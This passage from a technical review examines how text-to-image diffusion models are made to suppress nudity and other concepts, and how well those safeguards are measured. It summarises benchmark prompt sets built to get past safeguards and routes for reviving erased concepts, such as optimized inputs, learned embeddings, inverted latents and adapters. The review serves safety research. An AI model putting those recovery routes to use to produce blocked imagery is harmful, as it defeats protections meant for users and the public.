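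The timing matters far more than the area. The check must come late enough to have something to detect but early enough to leave enough steps for the correction. Replacing the attention output seems to work later in generation than a negative prompt does. Ban and colleagues found that a negative prompt could not remove an object once a little over a third of the steps had passed, whereas here a correction after 20 of 50 steps still cut nudity by nearly two-thirds. The models and targets differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

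Meng and colleagues used nudity to test the parts of the full method, which includes both checks. The last column gives the CLIP match with the prompt, which they report for only two versions.

| Version | Nudity | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.0% | 26.5 |
| First correction applied to the whole picture | 3.5% | 20.9 |
| Second correction limited to the region | 10.0% | |
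| Attention to the replacement text not spread out | 14.0% | |
| Negative prompt in place of the new attention output | 48.5% | |
| Prompt-to-Prompt editing in place of the new attention output | 50.0% | |

The region therefore protects the rest of the picture but does little to remove the nudity. The new attention output is what removes it, since a negative prompt that started at the same late point left most of the nudity in place. A negative prompt used from the beginning did better, at 18.5%, but still much worse than the full method.

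The fourth row concerns the start token, which takes nearly all the attention when the replacement text has little in common with what is already in the region. The text then has no effect. To prevent this, the method spreads the attention over more tokens by scaling down the scores, as *Attentive Eraser* does. So the attention weights matter for bringing in the replacement, but the result doesn't show that weakening the original word would have been enough.

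The second check lowers nudity from 13.5% to 4.0%. Some of the pictures it corrects must be ones the first check missed. In others, the first correction may have failed, and in a few, nudity could have formed outside the region. Counting these groups separately would show whether the design handles redirection or only catches what the first check missed.

### Choosing the region and the replacement by example

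"Sexual content" can mean a naked body, a sexual act or a suggestive pose, and each needs a different replacement. Kil and colleagues divide every harmful concept into groups like these. For each group, they collect harmful phrases, example pictures and safe phrases, such as "clothed person" for "naked body".

Their method first decides whether to act. It compares the direction in which the prompt is pulling the picture with the direction in which the harmful concept would pull it:

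cos(ε(p) − ε(∅), ε(harm) − ε(∅))

Unlike Ban and colleagues' test of reverse activation, this leaves out most of the shared noise. Once the value passes a threshold, the method stays on for the remaining steps. It then computes attention maps for the example phrases and pictures, and assigns each position to the group with the strongest match. Finally, it changes the noise prediction:

ε̂′ = ε̂ + g · Σ M(group) · (ε(safe) − ε(harm))

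Here M(group) is the mask for one group and g sets the strength. The method finds the region again at later steps, so its mask can follow content that starts to form somewhere else. Concept Corrector's mask can do the same. Concept Replacer combines maps from three early steps, so it would miss content that later forms outside the region those maps mark.

Kil and colleagues judged the pictures with an image-reading model that can also label a picture as irrelevant to the prompt. They counted a picture as safe if it showed no violation or only a partial one. The table gives the percentages of safe pictures for four sets of nudity prompts, most of them designed to get around safeguards. The SAFREE method removes the harmful part of the prompt's embeddings.

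| Method | UnlearnDiff | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | P4D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 64.1% | 45.6% | 35.9% | 25.2% |
| RECE | 90.1% | 54.4% | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| SAFREE | 87.3% | 83.5% | 75.4% | 70.9% |
| Example-Based Spatial Guidance | 97.2% | 96.2% | 84.2% | 97.4% |

RECE's low figure for Ring-A-Bell comes entirely from irrelevant pictures, since none of its pictures showed full nudity. On ordinary captions, the new method changed the unmodified model's pictures less than SAFREE did. Its FID, measured against the unmodified model's pictures instead of photographs, was 6.3, compared with 9.0 for SAFREE. The new method takes about five times as long per picture as the unmodified model for the same number of steps.

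Other kinds of harm were harder to suppress. Across seven I2P categories with 60 prompts each, the average share of safe images rose from 35.0% to 73.6%, but the share reached only 58.3% for self-harm and 46.7% for illegal activity.

Finding the right region matters to this method. Without the example pictures, the share of safe results fell from 58.3% to 35.0% for self-harm and from 88.3% to 71.7% for violence. Without the example phrases, it fell from 63.3% to 40.0% for harassment. Both changes shrink the mask, so it probably missed harmful content that the remaining examples didn't match. However, leaving out the pictures slightly improved the result for harassment. The main ablations don't include a version that steers the whole picture without a mask, so they don't show whether a good mask removes more harmful content than no mask.

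Replacing the groups with one average for each harmful concept lowered the overall share of safe pictures from 73.6% to 67.6%. Steering at every step, without first checking whether the concept was forming, lowered it to 63.8%. For shocking content alone, the share dropped from 93.3% to 63.3%. Steering too early may have brought some of the content back, as in reverse activation. But irrelevant pictures also count as failures, and the pictures matched their prompts less closely, so damage to the pictures could explain the drop equally well.

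## Whether the results carry over to diffusion transformers

Most of the experiments so far used U-Nets, whose cross-attention layers give researchers an obvious place to intervene. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 have no such layers. *EraseAnything++* (2026) reports that erasure methods designed for cross-attention remove concepts only partially in these models, leaving "concept residue".

### One attention operation for text and image

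A diffusion transformer puts the text tokens and image positions into one sequence, and each member can attend to all the others. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* divides this joint attention into four parts:

| | Reads from text tokens | Reads from image positions |
|---|---|---|
| Image position | Brings the prompt into the picture, like cross-attention | Keeps layout and shapes consistent, like self-attention |
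| Text token | Lets words pick up meaning from other words | Lets words pick up features from the picture |

The bottom row has no counterpart in a U-Net, where the text embeddings stay the same from layer to layer. In FLUX, the token "man" can pick up information about glasses from the word "glasses" or from the partly formed image, then pass it to the image in the next layer. Information about glasses can therefore still reach the image through "man" even if the image can't attend to "glasses".

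The softmax also covers text and image together. Suppose a position on the man's face gives 0.1 of its attention to the word "glasses", 0.2 to other text, 0.2 to another pair of glasses on a table and 0.5 to the rest of the picture. Masking the word raises the other three weights to about 0.22, 0.22 and 0.56, so 78% of the freed weight goes to image positions, including those on the other pair of glasses. In a U-Net, all of it would go to other text tokens.

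*SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) describes two more differences in FLUX.1. Its token embeddings come from T5, a text encoder that reads in both directions, so the embedding for "man" can carry information about glasses mentioned later in the prompt. FLUX.1 also receives a single CLIP summary of the prompt, which adjusts the calculations in every block without passing through attention, so attention suppression can't remove its influence.

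### Maps from attention outputs

Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, developed a way to locate concepts in these models, including concepts the prompt doesn't mention. It has four steps:

1. Choose some single-token concepts, such as "cat" and "sky", and compute their T5 embeddings.
2. In each layer, let these concept tokens attend to the image and to one another. The image and prompt don't attend to them, so the picture stays the same.
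3. At each image position, multiply the attention output by each concept's attention output, and apply a softmax over the concepts.
4. Average the resulting maps over several layers.

The map compares attention outputs at each position, whereas a normal attention map shows the weights used to compute them. Helbling and colleagues tested it by adding noise to real photographs and running them through FLUX.1-schnell, the fast version of FLUX.1. The first three columns give average IoU in percent, and the last gives average precision, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

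| Method | ImageNet photos | Pascal VOC, one kind of object | Pascal VOC, all photos | Precision on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM, Stable Diffusion 2 | 47.6 | 45.0 | Not given | 78.0 |
| DAAM, SDXL | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 | 88.8 |
| Attention weights, FLUX | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 | 87.2 |
| ConceptAttention, FLUX | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 | 90.5 |

The advantage over DAAM in SDXL is 6.4 points on ImageNet by IoU but 1.7 by precision. Much of the IoU advantage may therefore come from the threshold, which was each map's average value, rather than from how well the maps rank positions. The advantage is largest when a photograph can contain several kinds of objects and the method must choose the strongest concept at each position. DAAM may do badly there because, as Meng and colleagues found, the raw brightness of different words' maps is hard to compare.

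These maps are even weaker evidence of causation than ordinary attention maps, because the concept tokens can't affect the picture. A bright region shows only that the image features there resemble the concept. The method is therefore useful for finding unwanted content that the prompt never names, but it doesn't identify a connection that one could suppress to remove that content.

### Lowering attention in FLUX

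EraseAnything is the closest counterpart to the U-Net methods that fine-tune the model to reduce attention to the target concept. According to *FlowErase-RL* (2026), EraseAnything fine-tunes FLUX to erase the target using ESD's loss, adapted to FLUX, and a second loss that sums the attention values at the target's token positions. Further losses protect unrelated concepts.

Suppressing a word's attention can erase a concept in FLUX, but *EraseAnything++* calls this approach fragile. If the link between the concept and its expected token positions shifts, suppressing attention at those positions doesn't stop the concept from appearing.

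Schechter, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Erasure via Attention Redirection*, choose where the freed attention goes. They add an "eraser" token to FLUX.1-dev, the slower, full version of FLUX.1, and train its key with the loss

L = λ₁ · (attention to the target) + λ₂ · (change in other tokens' maps) + λ₃ · (error in reproducing the training image)

During training, the eraser token has the target's own value vector, so attention can move to it without changing the picture. During generation, a harmless value vector replaces that one, for example "person" for Spiderman or "hammer" for a chain saw. In the example maps, attention moves from the target to the eraser token, and the replacement appears in the picture. This redirection is deliberate and works because the eraser token now carries different content.

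*Concept Erasure via Attention Redirection* also tests whether fine-tuning brings erased concepts back. Across ten concepts, the erasure score was 0.194 with fine-tuning and 0.20 without it for the same categories. Concepts erased by other methods didn't reliably return either. But the fine-tuning data covered subjects such as celebrities and garbage trucks, so this was a much easier test than adapting a model specifically to produce unsafe pictures.

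### Introspective Attention Modulation

Azam, Rahmani and Akhtar (2026) studied that harder case in *Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, using FLUX.1-dev with an adapter, a small set of added weights, that makes the model produce unsafe images. Their method edits the attention during generation and leaves all the weights unchanged.

First, they train a logistic classifier for each attention head on examples labelled safe or unsafe. A penalty keeps most of the classifier's weights at zero, so it relies on a small part of the attention pattern. At each generation step, the method runs the network, records its attention Φ, and looks for a new pattern φ that minimizes

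L = Σ ‖φ − Φ(safe)‖² + λ · Σ ⟨φ, W⟩ + (1/η) · Σ KL(φ ‖ Φ)

The sums run over all layers and heads. The first term, for coherence, keeps φ close to a "safe reference attention". The second, for safety, multiplies the attention by the classifier weights W, so it is large when the pattern resembles those in unsafe examples. The third measures how far φ has moved from the original attention. The method makes five small updates and then runs the network again with the new pattern.

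The update rule leaves out the third term. Azam and colleagues rely on small updates to keep φ near its starting point. They also describe applying a softmax after each update, but φ already consists of attention weights. If the code did this, the attention would become almost uniform across thousands of tokens, so it probably does something different.

These are the percentages of pictures that NudeNet and Qwen-VL, an image-reading model, flagged. SneakyPrompts is a set of prompts designed to get past safety filters. FlowEdit is an image-editing method, and MCE is another erasure method.

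| Method | NudeNet, I2P | NudeNet, SneakyPrompts | Qwen-VL, I2P | Qwen-VL, SneakyPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted FLUX, no protection | 56.3 | 81.5 | 8.1 | 60.0 |
| UCE | 53.8 | 75.0 | 9.0 | 56.0 |
| ESD | 59.4 | 81.0 | 9.8 | 59.0 |
| EraseAnything | 54.9 | 73.0 | 8.9 | 54.0 |
| FlowEdit | 57.3 | 80.5 | 9.4 | 58.0 |
| MCE | 47.2 | 72.5 | 9.0 | 57.0 |
| Introspective Attention Modulation | 39.6 | 70.5 | 1.7 | 48.0 |

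The new method did best in every column and did not reduce how well pictures matched their prompts. But NudeNet still detected nudity in 39.6% of the I2P pictures and 70.5% of those from SneakyPrompts.

On I2P, ESD and FlowEdit raised the nudity rate, and all five rival methods raised the share of pictures that Qwen-VL flagged. Azam and colleagues conclude that concept erasure can backfire on modern architectures. But the increases are small. Qwen-VL flagged 75 of about 930 pictures without protection and 91 with ESD, a difference that chance could explain if the pictures are independent samples. The drop to 16 with the new method is far too large to explain that way.

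The adapter is also more likely than the architecture to explain the three methods' poor results on the adapted model. Konovalova and colleagues list figures for FLUX.1-dev without such an adapter, where UCE lowered the number of exposed body parts detected on I2P from 605 to 173, EraseAnything to 199, and ESD to 506. The adapter may therefore have largely undone the erasure.

On a third set of prompts, MMA-Diffusion, the new method had similar results, but the other methods had mixed ones. The table shows the nudity removal rate, where higher is better.

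| Method | Nudity removal rate |
|---|---|
| No protection | 45.9% |
| ESD | 42.5% |
| EraseAnything | 49.3% |
| UCE | 52.7% |
| FlowEdit | 57.6% |
| MCE | 59.5% |
| Introspective Attention Modulation, light setting | 57.8% |
| Introspective Attention Modulation | 76.5% |

In SDXL, the method raised a safety score on I2P from 43.0 to 93.0, so it isn't limited to transformers.

Azam and colleagues also varied the strength of the method through an "introspection ratio":

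| Setting | Ratio | NudeNet, I2P | NudeNet, SneakyPrompts | Qwen-VL, I2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.50 | 53.3% | 80.0% | 7.0% |
| Moderate | 0.40 | 45.5% | 78.0% | 4.0% |
| Strong | 0.25 | 39.6% | 70.5% | 1.7% |

They define the ratio as how far the method moves attention from the original toward the safe reference, as a share of the full distance. Under that definition, the "strong" setting makes the smallest correction, so either the definition or the labels must be reversed.

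### Where the safe reference comes from

The main unanswered question is how the method obtains its safe reference attention. Azam and colleagues say only that it is "readily available from the base model". This most naturally means that they run FLUX without the adapter on the same prompt and half-finished picture.

If so, part of the improvement may come from undoing the adapter's effect on attention. With the stated update size, the coherence term alone would close a fifth of the remaining pre-softmax gap to the reference at each update, or 67% of the original gap after five. The classifiers might then contribute little. Azam and colleagues tested safety weights λ of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, but not zero, which would have separated the two effects. Someone who still has the safe base model could also remove the adapter.

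Azam and colleagues mention no adapter in the SDXL test, which makes this reading less certain. Without an adapter, the base model's attention for an unsafe prompt would also be unsafe, so the reference would have to come from somewhere else, such as a safer prompt.

The formula also limits what the classifiers can learn. As written, it ties each weight in W to a fixed pair of positions in the sequence, so the same unsafe word would be weighted differently as the third word of a prompt than as the tenth. This could help explain the weaker results on SneakyPrompts, although Azam and colleagues attribute them more generally to limited coverage in the learned representation.

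### SHIFT: steering the text as it changes

Konovalova and colleagues steer the text features instead of the attention weights. Their method is similar to CASteer, which subtracts a concept from the cross-attention output, but they needed a new place to make the change and chose the text tokens as they leave each of FLUX.1's 19 double-stream blocks. These blocks keep text and image features separate outside the attention operation.

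Each block adds an update to the text features it receives. Correcting only the update would let any glasses content already in those features pass to the next block, so the method corrects the block's finished output, which contains both the features and the update.

They build steering vectors from prompt pairs, as CASteer does, but use a separate vector for each text token. They then subtract each vector with a strength that depends on how closely the prompt matches the target concept and on a classifier's estimate of whether that concept is still present. They steer the CLIP summary separately.

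In FLUX.1-schnell, this lowered the number of exposed body parts detected on I2P from 612 to 105, compared with 342 for concept ablation, the next-best method. In FLUX.1-dev, it lowered the number from 605 to 152, only slightly better than UCE's 173. Most of the remaining detections came from prompts that never name nudity. Konovalova and colleagues estimate that steering still reduced detections for these prompts by 73%, so the method doesn't depend on finding a particular word in the prompt.

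Removing small objects was harder. Two annotators judged 120 pictures for each target without knowing which ones had been steered.

| | No steering | Strength 10 | Strength 20 | Strength 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses present | 93.2% | 86.3% | 78.9% | 52.2% |
| Hat present | 90.0% | 82.6% | 71.5% | 47.8% |
| Smile present | 71.8% | 69.6% | 65.9% | 47.4% |
| Visual difference outside the target region | 0 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.54 |

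Even at the highest strength, about half the pictures still showed the target, and the area outside the target region had changed a great deal. Konovalova and colleagues call pixel-level locality an open problem. They don't record whether any of the changes outside that region were new glasses or hats.

The timing results from FLUX.1-schnell, a diffusion transformer, agree with those from U-Nets. Steering all four steps lowered the CLIP score for Snoopy from 28.0 to 18.7, and steering only the first two lowered it almost as much, to 18.8. Steering only the last two lowered it to 26.5, no more than steering the CLIP summary alone did. That summary therefore seems to play only a minor part in getting Snoopy into the image.

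*Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) gives a compatible account, in which unsafe content enters from the text in the first few steps and attention between image positions then amplifies it. But when a model edits an existing picture, unsafe content keeps entering from that picture through most of the process, so early suppression might not be enough.

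### Subtracting only the unwanted part

*Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* changes only what image positions read from the text. With Z⁺ for that output under the main prompt and Z⁻ for the output under a negative prompt, it computes

Z′ = Z⁺ − α · (Z⁻ − the part of Z⁻ that lies along Z⁺)

Suppose Z⁺ is (1, 0) and Z⁻ is (0.6, 0.8). With α = 1, subtracting all of Z⁻ gives (0.4, −0.8), which removes 60% of the wanted content. Subtracting only the part of Z⁻ at right angles to Z⁺ gives (1, −0.8), which keeps all of the wanted content.

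The negative prompt uses the same image features as the main prompt in every layer. When the researchers computed separate image features for the negative prompt, the pictures showed distortions shaped like the unwanted handbag or lamppost. This fits Ban and colleagues' idea that a negative prompt can act in the wrong place, though the evidence is again a few example pictures.

The test used 200 prompts that tend to produce something they don't mention, such as a bathtub for the prompt "A bathroom". An image-reading model checked whether this target was absent and rated image quality from 1 to 5.

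| Method | Target absent, FLUX.1-dev | Quality | Target absent, FLUX.1-schnell | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 14.4% | 4.73 | 24.5% | 4.48 |
| "Without" and the target added to the prompt | 3.9% | 4.77 | 4.1% | 4.51 |
| Negative prompt | 71.1% | 3.91 | 31.4% | 2.46 |
| Normalized Attention Guidance | 66.6% | 4.66 | 58.3% | 4.45 |
| Removal afterwards with Qwen-Image-Edit | 71.8% | 4.72 | 71.6% | 4.55 |
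| Orthogonal Negative Guidance | 86.9% | 4.63 | 85.3% | 4.39 |

The first row includes a comparison missing from Gautam and colleagues' study, a prompt that doesn't mention the object. Adding "without" and the object's name raised the object's frequency in FLUX.1-dev from 85.6% to 96.1%. The third row confirms that negative prompts work much worse in a model that runs in only four steps.

Orthogonal Negative Guidance does less well in two of the benchmark's six categories: things associated with a place or scene, and things associated with an event or action. These make up 124 of the 200 prompts. In one failure, softbox lights remain partly visible in a photography studio. The paper doesn't explain why. Perhaps the attention outputs for "photography studio" and "softbox lights" are so similar that little remains to subtract at right angles.

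The result also depends on which part of joint attention is edited. In a picture of a bicycle against a wall, applying the guidance to attention from image positions to text tokens removed an unwanted window. Applying it to all attention from the text tokens removed the bicycle and left the window. This is only one example, but it shows that an edit to the text side can suppress the wrong object.

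### U-Net findings that still need a test

Several U-Net findings now have at least some support in transformers, but the experiments most relevant to redirection are missing.

| Finding in U-Nets | Evidence from these transformer studies |
|---|---|
| Attention helps to locate objects | Tested on real photographs, with better maps from outputs than from weights |
| Early steps matter most | Tested for Snoopy in a four-step model |
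| Editing attention outputs can remove a concept | Tested for everyday objects, nudity and Snoopy |
| Content survives in end-of-text tokens when one suppresses only its word | Not tested |
| A brief early negative prompt can create an object | Not tested |
| Correcting one region removes nudity as well as correcting the whole picture | Not tested |
| Erasing an object moves its attributes to others | Not tested |

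Li and colleagues' experiment on glasses would be the most useful to repeat. In FLUX, it would have to block attention to the word "glasses", to the padding, and to both together, first from image tokens only and then from other text tokens as well. If the glasses disappeared only in the second case, the other text tokens must have been carrying the content to the image. A further run with the CLIP summary taken from "a man" would show whether any of the content reached the image by a route other than attention.

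## What the safety tests measure, and what they leave out

When a paper reports that a method removes 95% of nudity, the figure depends on the prompts, the detector and the detector's threshold. Researchers choose these differently, so results from separate papers are rarely comparable. Some choices also hide redirected content.

### I2P and nudity detectors

The I2P prompts come from *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022). The paper generated ten pictures per prompt and ran two classifiers on them, Q16 for inappropriate content in general and NudeNet for nudity. A picture failed if either classifier flagged it, but the paper counted only exposed genitals as nudity.

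Later studies used the same prompts but changed the rule. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) counts every exposed body part that NudeNet detects at a threshold of 0.6. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) instead counts pictures in which any exposed part on its list reaches 0.5. Kil and colleagues set the threshold at 0.8 because NudeNet raises many false alarms at lower settings. If NudeNet finds three exposed parts in a picture, with confidences of 0.55, 0.65 and 0.70, the first rule counts two body parts, the second counts one unsafe picture, and the third counts nothing.

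The choice of prompts matters as much. *SafeDiffusion-R1* reports 646 detections for unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the full set of prompts, which come from at most 14% of the pictures, assuming one picture per prompt. *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning* (2025) reports nudity in 24.7% of pictures when using only the prompts tagged "sexual", and the starting rate for Meng and colleagues' selection of extreme prompts was 61.5%.

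I2P is also a poor test of suppressing a word, because few of its prompts name the unsafe content. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) reports, based on example pictures, that the sexual prompts lead to nudity through a classical or painterly style instead. A method that fails on I2P might still work on a prompt that contains the word.

NudeNet detects only nudity, can flag swimwear, and scores a picture that has collapsed into noise as safe. To see how much these limits matter, Kil and colleagues scored the same pictures with NudeNet and with Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures. SGF, in the third row, is a form of negative guidance that they combined with SAFREE.

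| Method and prompt set | Flagged by NudeNet | Full violation, Qwen3-VL | Irrelevant, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECE, Ring-A-Bell | 8.9% | 0% | 45.6% |
| Example-Based Spatial Guidance, Ring-A-Bell | 11.4% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| SAFREE with SGF, P4D | 6.0% | 25.8% | 4.0% |
| Example-Based Spatial Guidance, P4D | 9.3% | 2.6% | 0% |

On Ring-A-Bell, NudeNet ranks RECE ahead, although nearly half of RECE's pictures no longer show a recognizable person. On P4D, NudeNet ranks SAFREE with SGF ahead. The vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, gives a different result on both tests, but collapse can't explain the gap on P4D because few of those pictures are irrelevant. Either NudeNet missed a lot of nudity at the high threshold, or Qwen3-VL flagged violations that weren't there.

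Qwen3-VL does tend to label too many pictures as violations. Kil and colleagues compared its labels with the majority view of human raters on 328 pictures. It identified 32 of the 34 pictures that the raters called full violations, but also gave that label to 53 others. Overall agreement was 82.6% when safe and partly safe pictures were counted as one class, ranging from 70.0% for harassment to 93.0% for sexual content. For nudity, NudeNet is therefore the likelier source of the error, though only 43 of the pictures were in the sexual content category.

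Some methods also use a vision-language model to steer generation. In *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models*, Tan, Cai and Asif (2026) ask the model a yes-or-no question during generation: does the estimated picture contain the target? As with Concept Corrector's simpler detectors, a fair test needs to evaluate the images with a different model from the one used to steer.

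### CLIP similarity and FID

CLIP similarity covers the whole picture, so its results can differ sharply from those of a test for the object itself. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) applied seven erasure methods to 13 concepts. One method was gradient ascent, which trains the model to get worse at drawing the target. On ordinary prompts, its pictures had a CLIP similarity to the erased concept of 24.3, the highest of the seven methods and so the worst result by that measure. But a classifier recognized the concept in only 0.6% of them, the second-best result. Perhaps the surroundings kept the similarity high, as a runway might when the airliner is missing.

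FID on ordinary captions can miss damage to related concepts, because those captions seldom mention the erased concept or its relatives. Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*, used MACE to erase cartoon characters from Stable Diffusion 1.5. FID improved slightly, from 13.2 to 12.9, but when prompts asked for other characters, the share of pictures showing them fell from 66.3% to 33.7%. FID on ordinary captions also can't reveal damage to pictures made from unsafe prompts, where a safety method intervenes most.

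### How moved content can pass as removed

*OPSD-Erase* (2026) builds its training and test prompts so that the erased concept is always the main subject, to avoid ambiguous cases where it is a background detail. This makes training cleaner, but in a test it encourages a judge to look only at the main subject.

In an invented example, a method erases "cat" and steers towards "dog". For the prompt "a cat on a sofa", the new picture shows a dog with tabby stripes on the sofa and, behind it, a small framed picture of a cat that wasn't in the original.

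| Instrument | Likely result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that gives the picture one label | "Dog" | Removed |
| CLIP similarity to "a cat" | Much lower, since the dog fills most of the picture | Mostly removed |
| Vision-language model asked whether the main subject is a cat | No | Removed |
| Object detector searching the whole picture | One cat, in the frame | Still present |
| Comparison with "a dog on a sofa" from the same starting noise | The stripes are new | An attribute has moved |

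A study using any of the first three would record a success. The detector would detect the cat only if its confidence passed the threshold, which is less certain for a small object. Even then, it would report only that a cat was present, unless the researchers also recorded its location. None of the first four would detect the stripes. Of the tests covered so far, Saha and colleagues' benchmark is closest to the last row, because it checks whether attributes appear on other objects.

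### Absent, blocked or gone

Researchers use "removed" and "erased" for three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Can steering during generation support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is absent from this picture | A search of the whole picture, including for attributes on other objects | Yes |
| The sampler blocks the concept | The same search over many prompts and starting noises, with the safeguard on | Yes |
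| The model no longer contains the concept | Attempts to bring the concept back with no safeguard other than the changed weights | No |

Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so even a perfect score for a steering method doesn't measure what the model contains. Retraining could in principle remove the concept from the model, but a low detection rate on ordinary prompts doesn't show that it has. Xie and colleagues distinguish both approaches from machine unlearning in the privacy sense, which aims to remove the influence of particular training pictures.

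Kil and colleagues make this distinction for their own method. They randomly disturbed the generation process while the safeguard was running, made 24 versions of a picture for each of 79 prompts, and kept the version that NudeNet rated least safe. Qwen3-VL found a full violation in one of the 79 pictures they kept. This is good evidence that the sampler blocks nudity under these disturbances, although one failure in 79 is compatible with a true failure rate of about 7%. They point out that the result is not evidence of permanent removal.

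### Prompts that describe a concept in other words

To show that a safeguard blocks a concept, researchers have to prompt for it in many ways. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) uses 10,000 prompts per concept because small sets miss synonyms and other descriptions. In *Unlearn in Context*, Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026) similarly object that erasure methods usually define their target by a keyword, although people can express a visual concept in many ways.

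The method PURE addresses this problem. Its first description, *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026), argues that edits based on the text encoder miss paraphrases that evoke a concept without naming it. PURE instead takes its information from inside the U-Net. It generates pictures from six short prompts for the target, such as "a photo of Pikachu", records the output of every cross-attention layer, and finds the main directions in those outputs. It does the same for related concepts that the model should keep. For each layer it then computes

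E = I − P(target) · (I − P(keep))

Here I leaves a vector unchanged, and each P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the recorded directions. E removes the target's directions but keeps everything the related concepts use. PURE multiplies the layer's key and value matrices by E once, and generation afterwards takes no longer than before.

Removing the recorded directions from the values makes sense because the edit works whichever token carries the content, as in Bae and colleagues' method. The reason for editing the keys is less clear. The directions describe sums of value vectors, and the derivation does not show that removing them from the keys changes the attention weights in a useful way.

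To test the idea, the researchers trained two simple classifiers to recognize the target, one from text embeddings and one from the recorded outputs. On longer, more varied prompts, the classifier trained on outputs recognized the target in about five times as many prompts as the other.

In the later version of the paper, Moon and colleagues rename the method CASE and test it with the benchmark's 10,000 prompts per concept. CURE is the most useful comparison because it makes the same kind of edit with directions from the text encoder. The figures are the percentages of pictures that showed the target.

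| Targets | Unmodified | CURE | PURE (renamed CASE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artistic styles | 65.5% | 42.7% | 20.7% |
| Cartoon characters | 85.5% | 46.3% | 7.7% |
| Celebrities | 68.5% | 48.2% | 10.2% |
| Nudity | 37.7% | 26.3% | 1.6% |

The source of the directions clearly matters. But the example prompts on the project's page, such as "Pikachu sitting on a pile of hay in a rustic barn", name the target. The scores therefore measure how well the edit handles varied prompts, without separating out those that omit the target's name.

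PURE is also weaker than AdaVD on some measures. AdaVD, which removes the target from the value vectors during generation, left cartoon characters in only 3.7% of pictures and preserved other characters better, at 66.7% compared with PURE's 59.8%. But on prompts designed to revive the target, it left the target in 34.1% of pictures, compared with 11.4% for PURE. PURE's lead for cartoon characters comes from an average that includes those prompts.

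### Knowledge left inside erased models

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues distinguish two ways retraining might work: avoidance, where the model learns to steer away from the concept but could still draw it, and destruction, where the model becomes unlikely to draw the concept however it is guided. Both look the same on ordinary prompts, so the researchers tried to bring the concept back by other routes. One was to search for an input that revives it. Another was to run the first 5 of 50 steps with the original model and the rest with the retrained one.

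The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognized the concept. The last column covers concepts the models were supposed to keep. The task-vector method trains a model to draw more of the target concept and then shifts the original weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for prompts that revive the concept and trains the model against them.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Optimized input | Finishing the original model's start | Unrelated concepts |
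|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 75.0% |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 3.6% | 65.9% | 37.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD, U-Net weights | 1.0% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 36.5% | 71.7% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 52.2% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 52.8% |

All seven methods seem to work on ordinary prompts, but the other tests show differences between them. The three methods that edit only cross-attention weights (UCE, RECE and the first version of ESD) are the easiest to reverse with an optimized input. This would be expected if such edits break the link between a word and a concept but leave the rest of the network able to generate the concept.

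The methods that resist recovery also damage unrelated concepts the most, so their low scores may partly reflect a general loss of ability. STEREO resisted recovery only partially. The recognition rate rose from 3.2% to 21.2% when the original model ran 10 steps instead of 5.

Having the erased model finish a picture that the original model started is an imperfect test, because the original model has already set much of the layout. Success shows that the erased model can supply the missing detail, but not that it could produce the object alone. Failure to recover a concept is weaker evidence than success, because a model that passes several tests may still fail another. In one example, adding extra noise during generation brought back a church after two kinds of optimized input had failed.

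Later changes to a model can accidentally bring back an erased concept. *UnlearnCanvas* (2024) found that erasing another concept sometimes reactivated one that the model had supposedly unlearned. A test run just after the first erasure would miss this.

### M-ErasureBench and its repair step

*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) presents a concept to the model in three ways. The first is an ordinary or adversarial text prompt. The second is a learned embedding, an artificial "word" fitted to a picture of the concept. The third is an inverted latent, a noisy starting point computed from such a picture, from which the model can rebuild something similar. People use both non-text methods for legitimate purposes, such as personalizing or editing pictures.

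The tests applied ESD, UCE and Receler to ten everyday targets, including airplanes, cats and trucks. The reproduction rate is the percentage of generated images in which an object detector found the target. For unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4, the rate was 96.1% on ordinary prompts.

| How the concept enters | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text prompt | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
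| Adversarial text prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Embedding learned on the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Latent from the original model, empty prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Latent from the erased model, empty prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

Weng and colleagues conclude that current methods disrupt the link between text and image but leave the concept in the model. The results for learned embeddings give this limited support, because an embedding fitted to a picture adds information from outside the model. The same technique can teach a model an object that was not in its training data. Still, a single embedding holds far less information than a picture, so the model has to supply most of the detail.

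The inverted latents are weaker evidence because they carry the layout of the source picture. A model trained without any airplanes might also rebuild one from such a latent. Repeating the test with a model like that would show how much of the 90-odd percent reflects remaining knowledge.

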